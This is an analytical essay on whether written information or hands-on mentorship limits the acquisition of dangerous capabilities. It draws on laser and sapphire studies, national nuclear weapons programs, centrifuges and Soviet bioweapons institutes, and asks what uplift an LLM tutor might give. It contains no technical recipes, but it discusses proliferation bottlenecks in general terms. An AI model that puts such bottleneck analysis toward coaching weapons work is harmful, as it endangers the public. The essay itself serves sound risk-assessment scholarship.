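# Written Information or Mentorship: What Limits the Acquisition of Dangerous Technical Capabilities, and What It Means for AI

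## What written instructions carry and what a mentor adds

People can learn to build something difficult by reading about it, asking others who have built it, and practising. Governments can restrict each of these for dangerous technology by classifying documents, keeping track of experts, and licensing the places where people practise. The most effective restriction depends on which kind of learning people find hardest to do without. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text and often images, that answer questions and carry out tasks. They can now supply written information faster than a library can. They can also suggest why an attempt failed when a learner describes it, which used to require another person.

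In interactive troubleshooting, a learner reports what went wrong and receives a diagnosis fitted to that case. This is one part of mentorship, which is sustained help from a more skilled person and also includes demonstration, judgement about what to try, and encouragement. If the people who tried and failed to acquire dangerous capabilities lacked documents, the concern is a model that reproduces those documents. If they had the documents but lacked a mentor, a model that does almost no harm by supplying information could still be dangerous as a tutor.

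### Knowledge that people cannot tell

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and a stranger can use from the text alone. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it.

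According to Polanyi, people performing a skill attend to the whole performance and rely on the movements that make it up without focusing on them. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. Because experts don't attend to these details when they perform well, they may have little to report about them when they write instructions.

According to Polanyi, people can teach skills that they cannot fully put into words, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher was unable to say. Studies of movement can name some of the component acts of a skill, which helps in training, but a learner who has mastered each act must still work out how to combine them. Polanyi thought the same of judgement. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he considered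 that knowledge useless until the student had learnt to apply it at the bedside, practising under a teacher.

"Cannot tell" is slippery, though. It could mean that nobody has got round to telling, that nobody could tell all of it at once, or that nobody could ever tell it. The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career on the difference, and Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds:

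- Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten but writable: people could describe it if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in trained hands and senses, like balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the give and take of traffic, and a person picks it up by living among those who have it.

Relational knowledge matters most here and is the least mysterious of the three kinds. Collins wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Until somebody spells it out, however, it feels to the learner exactly like the other two kinds, because they can get it only by spending time with a person who has it. The three kinds also usually occur together, which is why Collins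 did not distinguish between them in his earlier work.

Writing a skill down does not guarantee that a reader can use it. Polanyi's rule for staying on a bicycle is to steer towards the side of the fall, on a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of lean. No human rides by this formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, so Collins concluded that this part of cycling was less tacit than it had seemed. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objected that a fact about robots cannot change what a human cyclist knows. Thornton's view is the better guide to what a human learner can do with a document, because the formula helps only if a machine does the riding.

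The three kinds are also an unreliable guide to what machines will never do. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive, because driving depends on bodily skill, and that Collins thought they could never drive to a destination through traffic, because that depends on social knowledge. Driverless taxis now drive to destinations through traffic every day. The classification is more useful for describing what a human learner lacks.

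### Seven laboratories and a laser

Collins developed these ideas by studying physicists' failed attempts to build a laser. In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new and more powerful kind of gas laser that it had first run two years earlier and kept secret. Other groups wanted one. The device was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

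*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) covers seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built the laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, one of them for defence, and five were university departments. Collins found them by asking each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers citing the original work. These checks turned up three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed members of each laboratory at length and toured the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come to Britain. The laser suited a study of learning well because anyone can tell whether it works.

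Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Of the twelve transfers of know-how he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long stay. A single visit was often not enough, and people whose lasers failed after they returned home visited again or telephoned. One British laboratory gave up trying to build a laser and bought a commercial model.

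Who provided the help mattered as much as the contact. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Even the experts did not know everything that made their lasers work. One physicist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that another group's laser had succeeded because of a property of one component that everybody then thought insignificant, and that only experience had let him see this. In another case, a source laboratory supplied exact equations for a part and gave the impression that it had to be made very precisely. One group found that precision impossible to reach, while two others made the part crudely and succeeded completely. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, which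 a conversation between the British groups would have saved.

The scientists rarely had such conversations. The universities saw one another as competitors, and when Collins told them which other groups had the same problem, they arranged no new contacts. Most of the help in Britain came from the defence laboratory, which was far enough ahead to have little to fear from sharing. Access also depended on existing ties. Eleven of the twelve links rested on earlier exchanges of information, a shared employer or some direct or indirect acquaintance. One North American link existed because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone in the other laboratory. The only link that began with a letter from a stranger nearly broke down. Helping others also took time from the helpers' own research. One of the inventors said that requests for talks and appearances had halted his programme for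 a year. Help from people who know how to do the work is scarce even among law-abiding scientists who publish their results, and it is much harder to get for anyone who has to hide the work's purpose.

### The sapphire measurements

The second study concerned a measurement rather than a device, and the groups involved had much closer contact. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported very high values, up to 400 million, for the "quality factor" of sapphire, which measures how long a crystal keeps ringing after it is struck. Physicists building gravitational wave detectors needed a material with a high quality factor. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the Russian results, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. Some in the West began to doubt the Russian results.

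Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the Glasgow group. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried twenty set-ups on it over three weeks without getting a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him about it, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

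The group stayed confident despite this because they had watched him work. The team's leader described how Checkhov would suggest a slight change and the reading would improve, or warn that another change would make things worse, and it would. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a value above 100 million, the first outside Moscow. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had passed from one group to the other.

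When Collins asked the Glasgow team what they had learned, their leader said patience. They used to make several runs in a morning, get the same number each time and accept it as the result. Checkhov would spend days making tiny variations before he believed such a number. He also prepared for exploratory runs in about half the time they took, because he accepted rougher conditions for those runs and saved the best ones for the final measurement.

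Some of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book had appeared in English in 1985, and one of its diagrams showed a choice that turned out to matter, but a reader could easily have taken the diagram for a rough sketch. The book also mentioned that a certain step was important, but did not convey how much care it needed. Collins doubts that degrees of care can be described exactly. One of the Glasgow physicists, who judged that step by eye, said, "There's a feel for what's enough and what's too much."

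### What interviews can prove

Studies like these are good at showing who had which documents, when they failed, whom they then visited, and what changed afterwards, but they are much weaker at showing causes. Collins had no comparison group. The laboratories that made useful visits also had the right contacts, and perhaps more money or determination, and any of these could have helped them succeed. He chose the laser partly because it suited his argument, and admitted that a new experimental field was "untypically suitable" for making it. Memory is another problem. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), half a century later, Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. His 1974 paper describes the early articles as claims to priority and little else. Later articles were better, which may account for some of the difference. The discrepancy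 matters because the failures are evidence of a limit to writing itself only if the instructions were good.

Plenty of evidence supports the second reading, because people were holding things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article gives enough to show that you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nobody refused a visit outright, but some hosts answered every question and volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask. They admitted this to Collins only under detailed technical questioning. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) gives secrets more attention than Collins did, because they are hard to classify as either tacit or explicit. Collins came to agree that much of what the laser builders had lacked was relational. In the sapphire case, too, he found no knowledge of the kind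 that is hardest to put into words, though some of it came down to feel.

Thornton raises a different objection, that part of what passed between the laser laboratories was not knowledge at all. Visitors copied a feature of a working laser without knowing that it mattered, and their hosts did not know either. Whether or not this counts as knowledge, nobody could have written such a feature down as important or given it as the answer to a question. It spread only because people copied the whole apparatus.

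Contact was not strictly necessary either. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that the British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. An Australian group briefly reported its own confirmation of the sapphire result in July 1999, a few weeks after Glasgow's success. People with enough skill and time can succeed through practice. These barriers also weaken over time. As a field matures, its members discover what they had been doing without noticing, write it down, and eventually build it into equipment that anyone can buy. Two firms were selling TEA lasers within a few years of the announcement. Other sociologists have asked whether the know-how behind nuclear weapons could instead die out with the people who hold it, so that the weapons become in a sense uninvented.

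The two studies suggest that the documents available at the time were not enough for capable professionals, and that contact with someone who had done the work usually came before success. They do not show that better documents would have failed, and they do not cover beginners, who would presumably have needed more help of every kind.

### The separate jobs of a mentor

The "contact" that Checkhov and the laser builders' hosts provided included at least six kinds of help, and a learner might get some of them from a source other than a person.

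An experienced mentor can help a beginner choose among sources by saying which documents to ignore. The laser builders faced rival designs, each with its own justification, and an early literature that some of them thought more misleading than helpful. One man trusted a particular design because he had seen it running. A mentor can also demonstrate, which passes on things that neither person could put into words. In a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi says that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master picks up rules of the art that the master does not know either.

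Diagnosing a failure is different from catching an error that the learner cannot see, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. A learner who needs a diagnosis knows that something is wrong and can report it. The Glasgow team did this in writing and learned that the crystal itself was poorer than promised, an answer no book could have contained. But learners cannot report an error they haven't noticed. The Glasgow physicists did not know that their preparation was needlessly slow or that they were stopping too early, so they had no reason to ask. They found out because they and Checkhov were at the same machine together.

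A mentor also judges what to try next, which was most of what Checkhov did all day. An experiment of this kind has far more adjustable features than anyone could test, and experience narrows them down. The mentor's last job is to sustain effort. A physicist told Collins that starting a certain older laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it does. Part of this job could be done in print. Collins proposed that scientists publish a rough measure of difficulty along with their results. His invented example was 17 months and about 165 runs to the first success, and around seven runs for each new sample since. Such a measure would be very useful to a reader who has failed thirty times.

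Nobody in either study compared ways of delivering help side by side, so the ratings below are inferences from what happened in them.

| Job | Written text | Video | Archive of old answers | Live exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among sources | Partly, through a good review | Little | Partly, if users rate what worked | Yes |
| Demonstrating | Poorly | What the eye and ear can catch, without the feel | Poorly | In person, or partly over a camera |
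| Diagnosing failures | Common faults only | Common faults only | Yes, if someone had the same fault and described it alike | Yes, within what the learner reports |
| Catching unseen errors | Checklists | Learners can compare their work with the film | Little | Only if the helper can see the work |
| Judging what to try next | A fixed order of steps | A fixed order of steps | The routes that others took | Yes |
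| Sustaining effort | Evidence that it works and how long it took | The same, more vividly | Company in failure | Yes |

An LLM offers a live exchange and can draw on a vast archive. But it also resembles the go-betweens in the laser study, who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. Two failures are weak evidence, though, and those go-betweens were passing on what they had learned from one or two laboratories, whereas a model has been trained on the accounts of many people who failed and then succeeded. How well an LLM can do a mentor's work remains to be tested.

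### Bottlenecks and uplift

A mentor who is excellent at one job may make no difference if the learner was going to fail for another reason. A bottleneck is the stage or input whose improvement would raise the chance of overall success the most. Take an amateur making a telescope mirror in four stages, with invented chances of success of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. If each figure is the chance of getting through that stage having passed the ones before it, the chance of finishing is their product:

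0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

Perfect instructions for the first stage would raise its chance of success from 0.9 to 1 and the overall chance to about 17%. Help that doubled the third stage's chance to 0.6 would raise the overall chance to 30%. Making the other three stages certain would also give 30%, so in this example an adviser who is superb at those three would help no more than one who is fairly good at the third.

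In a chain like this, improving any stage by a given proportion improves the whole by the same proportion, but the stages differ in how much they can improve. The first can gain only a ninth, while the third could more than triple. But if the third stage depended on manual skill, and no available help could lift it above 0.33, the whole would rise only to about 17%, whereas help that made the fourth stage certain would raise it to 22%. The stage with the lowest figure is therefore the likely bottleneck, but whether it is one depends on how much the available help can improve it.

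Retries complicate the calculation. If the amateur can attempt the third stage three times, and each attempt has an independent 0.3 chance of success, the chance of getting through it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and the chance of a finished mirror is about 33%. But a learner who makes the same unnoticed mistake every time gains nothing from trying again. Much of the value of diagnosis is that it helps learners change what they do after a failure, and a test that allows each person only one attempt won't measure this benefit.

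Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI model compared with what the same person could achieve using other available resources. It therefore depends on how much those resources already help. Suppose a model raises the amateur's chance of success at the third stage from 0.3 to 0.6. Compared with having no help, the amateur's chance of finishing a mirror rises by about 15 percentage points. If a search engine and a hobbyists' forum would already have raised the third-stage chance to 0.5, the amateur's chance of finishing without the model was 25%, and the uplift is 5 points.

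## Nuclear weapons programs: documents, visiting experts and independent discovery

Most governments that wanted nuclear weapons worked from whatever documents they could find or steal and left their own engineers to fill the gaps, because they had no successful laboratory to telephone, as a British laser builder did in 1971. Their programs show how far written information takes capable people who have money but no teacher. Unlike a laser, a nuclear weapon also needs fissile material, the substance that releases its energy, and every early program had to build an industry to produce it. A country could therefore know how to design a weapon and still fail because it lacked the material.

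### Los Alamos and its designers

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, made the best-known argument that documents are not enough. Their 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists expected a small job. They had the basic idea of the bomb by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner had warned his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once the fissile material existed. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans were for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical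 staff numbered about 3,000.

Part of that growth came from a decision to do more of the work on site, but much of it came from practical problems that the physicists had thought were simple. The laboratory hired an entomologist for skill in handling tiny samples. The physicists' work on one problem outside their field was too formal and mathematical until Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist, arrived. They reportedly got most of their intuitive understanding of the problem from talking to him. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may just have lacked explicit knowledge from other professions, such as engineering. They tentatively think the history also points to a need for unwritten skill, but the historians they relied on had been asking other questions.

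Their second body of evidence comes from interviews with more than forty current and retired staff at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. By the late 1980s, the laboratories had spent four decades putting their knowledge into writing and into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers still did not think the programs could replace experience. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's measured yield came within 25% of it. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years of working beside senior designers to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried and failed to write a classified textbook covering everything the job required. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

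The factories relied on designers too. When workers found a nick or a scratch on a part, somebody had to decide whether it mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such queries a month for each weapon system. The factories needed this interactive troubleshooting even though the organisation already owned every relevant document.

The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their own judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing could train a designer supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs, denied the role of judgement. A harder problem is that nearly all of these people had worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter a great deal, so what they said may not apply to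 cruder ones.

### Countries that repeated the work

If documents were enough, a country with a good set of them and the fissile material should have been able to copy a nuclear weapon easily. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried, with help from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who belonged to the British team at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union documents that included a detailed diagram and description of the first bomb. In Britain, he and other members of the Los Alamos team, which had numbered more than twenty, worked on the British bomb. They had left their official papers in America and compiled a working manual largely from memory.

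Both copies took longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number. According to Khariton, the stolen information saved little experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments themselves. It did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

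In 1944, British planners envisaged an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952, the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The twenty British staff who had worked at Los Alamos, a laboratory of thousands, had not seen every part of its work, and knowing what the finished bomb was like was not enough to make one. The British had wanted to copy a design that was known to work because it was safer, but they changed the design twice.

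| Program | Start to first test | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | No earlier program to draw on |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed stolen description |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Manual written largely from memory, and staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some useful papers that Soviet advisers left behind |
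| India | About 1964–1974 | Unclear |

The Soviet program, which received documents from Fuchs, took a year less than the British program, which had him on its staff. That difference could easily be due to priorities and money rather than any advantage of documents over in-person help. Stalin gave the Soviet program top priority, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material. For the same reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to draw any conclusion from the dates about how long it takes to design a weapon. Nobody knows how quickly any of these countries would have finished if fissile material had been available from the start.

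Livermore did have the material, because it could draw on the American stock. Its staff could also read what Los Alamos had written, though few of them had ever designed a weapon and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, uses the episode to argue that equal access to classified information did not give a new group the skill it needed. The episode is weaker evidence about documents, because Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something new instead of copying Los Alamos. Its failures therefore do not show that a team following the documents would have failed.

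As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish in 1995, the first test in every foreign program had succeeded. They accept that this counts against a strong version of their argument. If the essential skills could pass only from person to person, some of these countries should have failed at first. Thorough preparation may be one reason they did not. Fissile material cost so much that no government had an incentive to skimp on the design work before a test.

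### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from their evidence that if part of the skill of making nuclear weapons exists only in people, it will disappear when they retire without training successors, and anyone who wants it back will have to go through something like the original development again. This conflicts with the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics will always be in the textbooks. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that reinvention would remain possible but would be much harder than most people assume.

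They had a small example of how such a loss might begin. In 1958, the United States began a voluntary pause in testing that lasted three years. Staff who were there recalled that, as some senior people left, the younger ones came to believe whatever the computer programs predicted. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated one effect, which cast doubt on many of the country's weapons.

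The claim needs major qualifications. Everyone now knows that a nuclear weapon can work, so governments are more willing to pay for an attempt and engineers are more likely to keep going after a failure. People can also learn related skills in the civilian nuclear industry and conventional engineering. A group content with a crude device might avoid much of the work that national programs did.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon with ordinary tools and public knowledge. But an analysis he later co-authored emphasised the obstacles, including the need for people thoroughly informed in several distinct fields and the fact that published procedures probably wouldn't go smoothly without someone who had experience of them. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the later account more convincing but could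 not rule out the earlier one, since nobody is known to have tried. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a program and gives other countries more time to notice it.

Dennis reaches much the same view, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. Ritchie (2023) later broadened the idea in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treating the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

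### The Nth Country Experiment

An American government experiment at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which then included Livermore, tested whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons and no access to secrets could produce a credible design from public sources. The "Nth country" in the project's name was whichever one would be next to get the bomb. Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967.

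The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined when Pipkorn left for a full-time job at Livermore, so the three physicists usually mentioned in accounts seem to have worked two at a time. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified American documents, notes that the organisers had planned for one year. The work took about three years, part-time. The State Department announced that the physicists had achieved a workable design.

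Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the three began in a university library, where they found plenty of material published under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for spreading civilian nuclear technology. Dobson, one of the three, later said that their great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. After they submitted the design, they heard nothing for some time, and officials sent them around the country to lecture on it. At the last briefing, a Livermore designer told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

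They did this with test results as well as text. When they wanted a test, they wrote a detailed description of it and passed it to an intermediary, and weapon designers whom they never met calculated the result and sent it back. They could therefore check whether each idea was any good without a laboratory or the skill to run one. The accounts describe results and not advice, so this was less than mentorship, but it was much more help than a library could give. Nobody gave the same task to a second team without this service, so its contribution is unknown.

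*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) brought the experiment to wide attention, and some newspapers then reported that students had "built" a bomb. A historian's blog post, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), objects that they built nothing. A design specifies a finished object. To turn it into a weapon, someone must obtain the material, make parts that match the drawings, check that they do, and assemble everything safely. Work of this kind was the main reason Los Alamos grew from 43 planned places to thousands of staff. The experts who assessed the Nth Country design could say that it would have worked if built, but nobody found out whether Dobson and his colleagues could have built it.

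The experiment therefore fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better than it first appears to, since they also thought that the idea of the bomb was public and that outsiders could sketch a feasible design. Nautilus concludes that fissile material, not scientific know-how, was the limiting factor. The experiment supports this only in part. It showed that a few trained physicists could produce a credible design with some expert feedback, but the participants did not have to get the material or build the weapon, so it did not compare how hard those two steps are.

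### Help from other countries

Civilian nuclear cooperation seems, on average, to make nuclear weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced security threats. Critics of Atoms for Peace have long said the same, and Hymans (2023) describes how their view went from a minority opinion to a widely held one after India's 1974 explosion and the exposure of Iraq's program in 1991. It is hard to tell from the statistics why cooperation and weapons programs go together, because a government that already wants a weapon has a reason to seek civilian agreements, and suppliers may prefer partners with capable scientists. The statistics also don't separate the effect of training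 from that of equipment.

The illicit nuclear trade of later decades helped its customers less than many people feared. Iran, North Korea and Libya all bought or exchanged nuclear technology through informal networks. In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) argued that these countries lacked the tacit knowledge to manage alone, which kept them dependent on a small number of more advanced suppliers, such as Pakistan. The paper reviewed the three countries' technical progress and concluded that none had been able to cut its development time significantly. In later work, Montgomery argued that assistance can even impede a nuclear program.

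Libya's case suggests that outside help can be wasted on a country without the skills to use it. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently offered Libya a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it, and notes that Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Pakistan itself reportedly received a proven weapon design from China and still needed several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a recipe does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Both accounts rest largely on press reports and officials' statements, and the programs were secret, so missing skills may not have been the only cause of delay.

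Iraq provides better evidence, because international inspectors dismantled its program after the 1991 Gulf War. The government had ample money and computing power, and a fairly large technical workforce. Its scientists had searched the literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment they wanted from Western companies. After about fifteen years, they still had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the judgement that the program's great weakness was a shortage of skilled people. That shortage was not its only problem, because Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and forced the program onto a harder route.

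Countries that built nuclear weapons seldom relied on hired foreigners. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that their scientists and engineers almost always came from the country itself, and that many of the first generation had trained abroad and returned. South Africa sent students to foreign nuclear facilities in the 1960s, mostly to learn peaceful technology. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. The mass departure of unemployed Soviet weapon scientists to hostile states, which Western governments spent heavily to prevent in the 1990s, never happened.

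The laser had spread in much the same way. Pakistan also fits the pattern, since its best-known import was the knowledge Khan gained while working at a European enrichment company. Training abroad did not guarantee success. Carrigan lists Iraq among the countries that followed the pattern, and Iraq never built a weapon. The rule about foreigners also has exceptions. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a particular skill.

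### Centrifuges and small teams

The strongest evidence against the need for outside experts comes from the gas centrifuge, one way of producing fissile material. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a secret report in which a contractor judged that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant covertly, and would need experienced help only to finish sooner.

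Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined the history of some twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states can build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance. Kemp, a former adviser to the State Department, also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen national programs. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Building a plant requires a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, according to a passage from the study reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

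Kemp explains this by arguing that the technology stayed the same while the industry around it improved. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the necessary engineering and manufacturing tools were state of the art in the 1950s, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Skills once limited to a few specialists became part of ordinary industry, as happened with the laser.

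These teams were engineers in countries with supporting industry, and they learned to build centrifuges by experimenting until the machines worked, not simply by reading. Their programs show that practice can replace a mentor when a team has suitable training and enough time. Kemp found that the remaining difficulty was running a research and development program at all. He thought that political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions had held back Libya and possibly Iraq, the same two countries that other writers use as examples of missing tacit knowledge. Poor management and lack of skill can lead to similar failures, and the published evidence does not fully separate the two explanations.

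Kemp's result also covers only one part of making a weapon, the production of fissile material. Most of the countries with centrifuges chose not to try to make a weapon, so we can't learn from them how hard the remaining steps would have been.

### Information, people, materials and industry

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and gave them up. Ten successes and a few well-documented failures are a small sample for separating the effects of documents, experts, money, urgency, management and the state of industry at the time. The cases aren't independent either, since later programs learned from earlier ones that a bomb was possible. Because of secrecy, historians know most about the oldest programs, whose engineers had to build equipment that later programs could buy, and least about the recent programs that are said to have received the most help.

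Despite these problems, the evidence supports some conclusions. A lack of written information about weapon design did not clearly stop a government in any of the well-documented cases, and governments that had this information still had to do the practical work. Engineers learned from stolen or donated documents which approach was worth pursuing, which may have saved a good deal of money, but the Soviet, British and Pakistani teams still needed years to make the design work. A country's own engineers, with experience in related fields and competent managers, usually mattered most. Foreign training often helped to produce these engineers, and foreign experts could sometimes speed up their work.

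Most of the effort went into material and industrial capacity. One American site that produced fissile material employed 45,000 construction workers at its peak, about a thousand times as many people as the first plan for Los Alamos called for. Producing the material was probably the bottleneck for the early programs, and better design information would have changed little. Kemp's evidence suggests that this barrier has since fallen for many states, though not necessarily for anyone without a state's resources.

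For a group that stole or bought fissile material, the main obstacle would become designing and building the weapon, where the unwritten skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe matter most. Such a group would also be less able than a government to absorb years of failed attempts, so a shortage of skill that only delayed Britain or the Soviet Union might end its project, though no known case has tested either claim.

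## Biological weapons programs: expertise, organisation and secrecy

The early nuclear programs spent most of their effort producing fissile material. Biological weapons have no equivalent barrier, because universities, hospitals and drug companies already work with living organisms and own much of the equipment that a weapons program would want. Very few governments have made a biological weapon that worked, although American officials have been saying since the 1980s that the lack of such a barrier must make these weapons easy to produce.

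Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks the officials were looking at the wrong obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a program can collect the information and experts it needs and still fail because of how it organises and manages them. She developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title, which covers the American and Soviet programs at length and those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo more briefly. She used archives and interviews with former staff in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan, including scientists, technicians, managers and administrators.

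### Skill that belonged to teams

In her essay *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal knowledge, which one person builds up over years of practice, from communal knowledge, which a team builds up by working together and no member has in full. Communal knowledge is narrower than Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a whole society. Much of what a team knows may be ordinary, such as who noticed what last year and whom to ask about it, but it is spread over so many people that nobody could write it all down.

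Such knowledge spreads through daily contact. The most successful sites put scientists, technicians and managers close together and let them talk freely and even socialise. People who had moved between units were also useful, because they knew who could help with a given problem.

The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, an institute that the Soviet program set up in the 1970s. Its first staff, who came from the local university in Novosibirsk, were accomplished scientists under a well-known director, but none had worked on weapons. They spent the institute's first five years learning weapons work, trained by experienced weapons scientists from another Russian facility. Veterans of the American program, who had no predecessors to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew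 enough.

The fifteen-year difference does not show how much time good teachers save. The Americans began in the 1940s, when biologists knew much less, and the two figures measure different things: one is a period in an institute's history, and the other is a feeling that people recalled decades later. The five years may be more informative, since experts in a neighbouring field still needed that long with teachers on site.

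In a second Soviet case, a Russian institute that had designed a weapon sent extensive written instructions and samples, but no staff, to the facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that was to produce it. The staff there could not produce the weapon from these materials, and the job took five years. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the method to the new site then took three additional years of testing, and the result differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports the same trouble with another Soviet weapon. This is better evidence than the laser study, because the people who wrote the instructions belonged to the same program as those who used them and had every reason to want them to work.

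Programs lose communal knowledge when a team breaks up, because each member leaves with only part of it. Retirement has a similar effect. In the early 2000s, the American nuclear complex tried to remake something it had produced during the Cold War, and ran into delays and rising costs because the people with the specialist skills had left.

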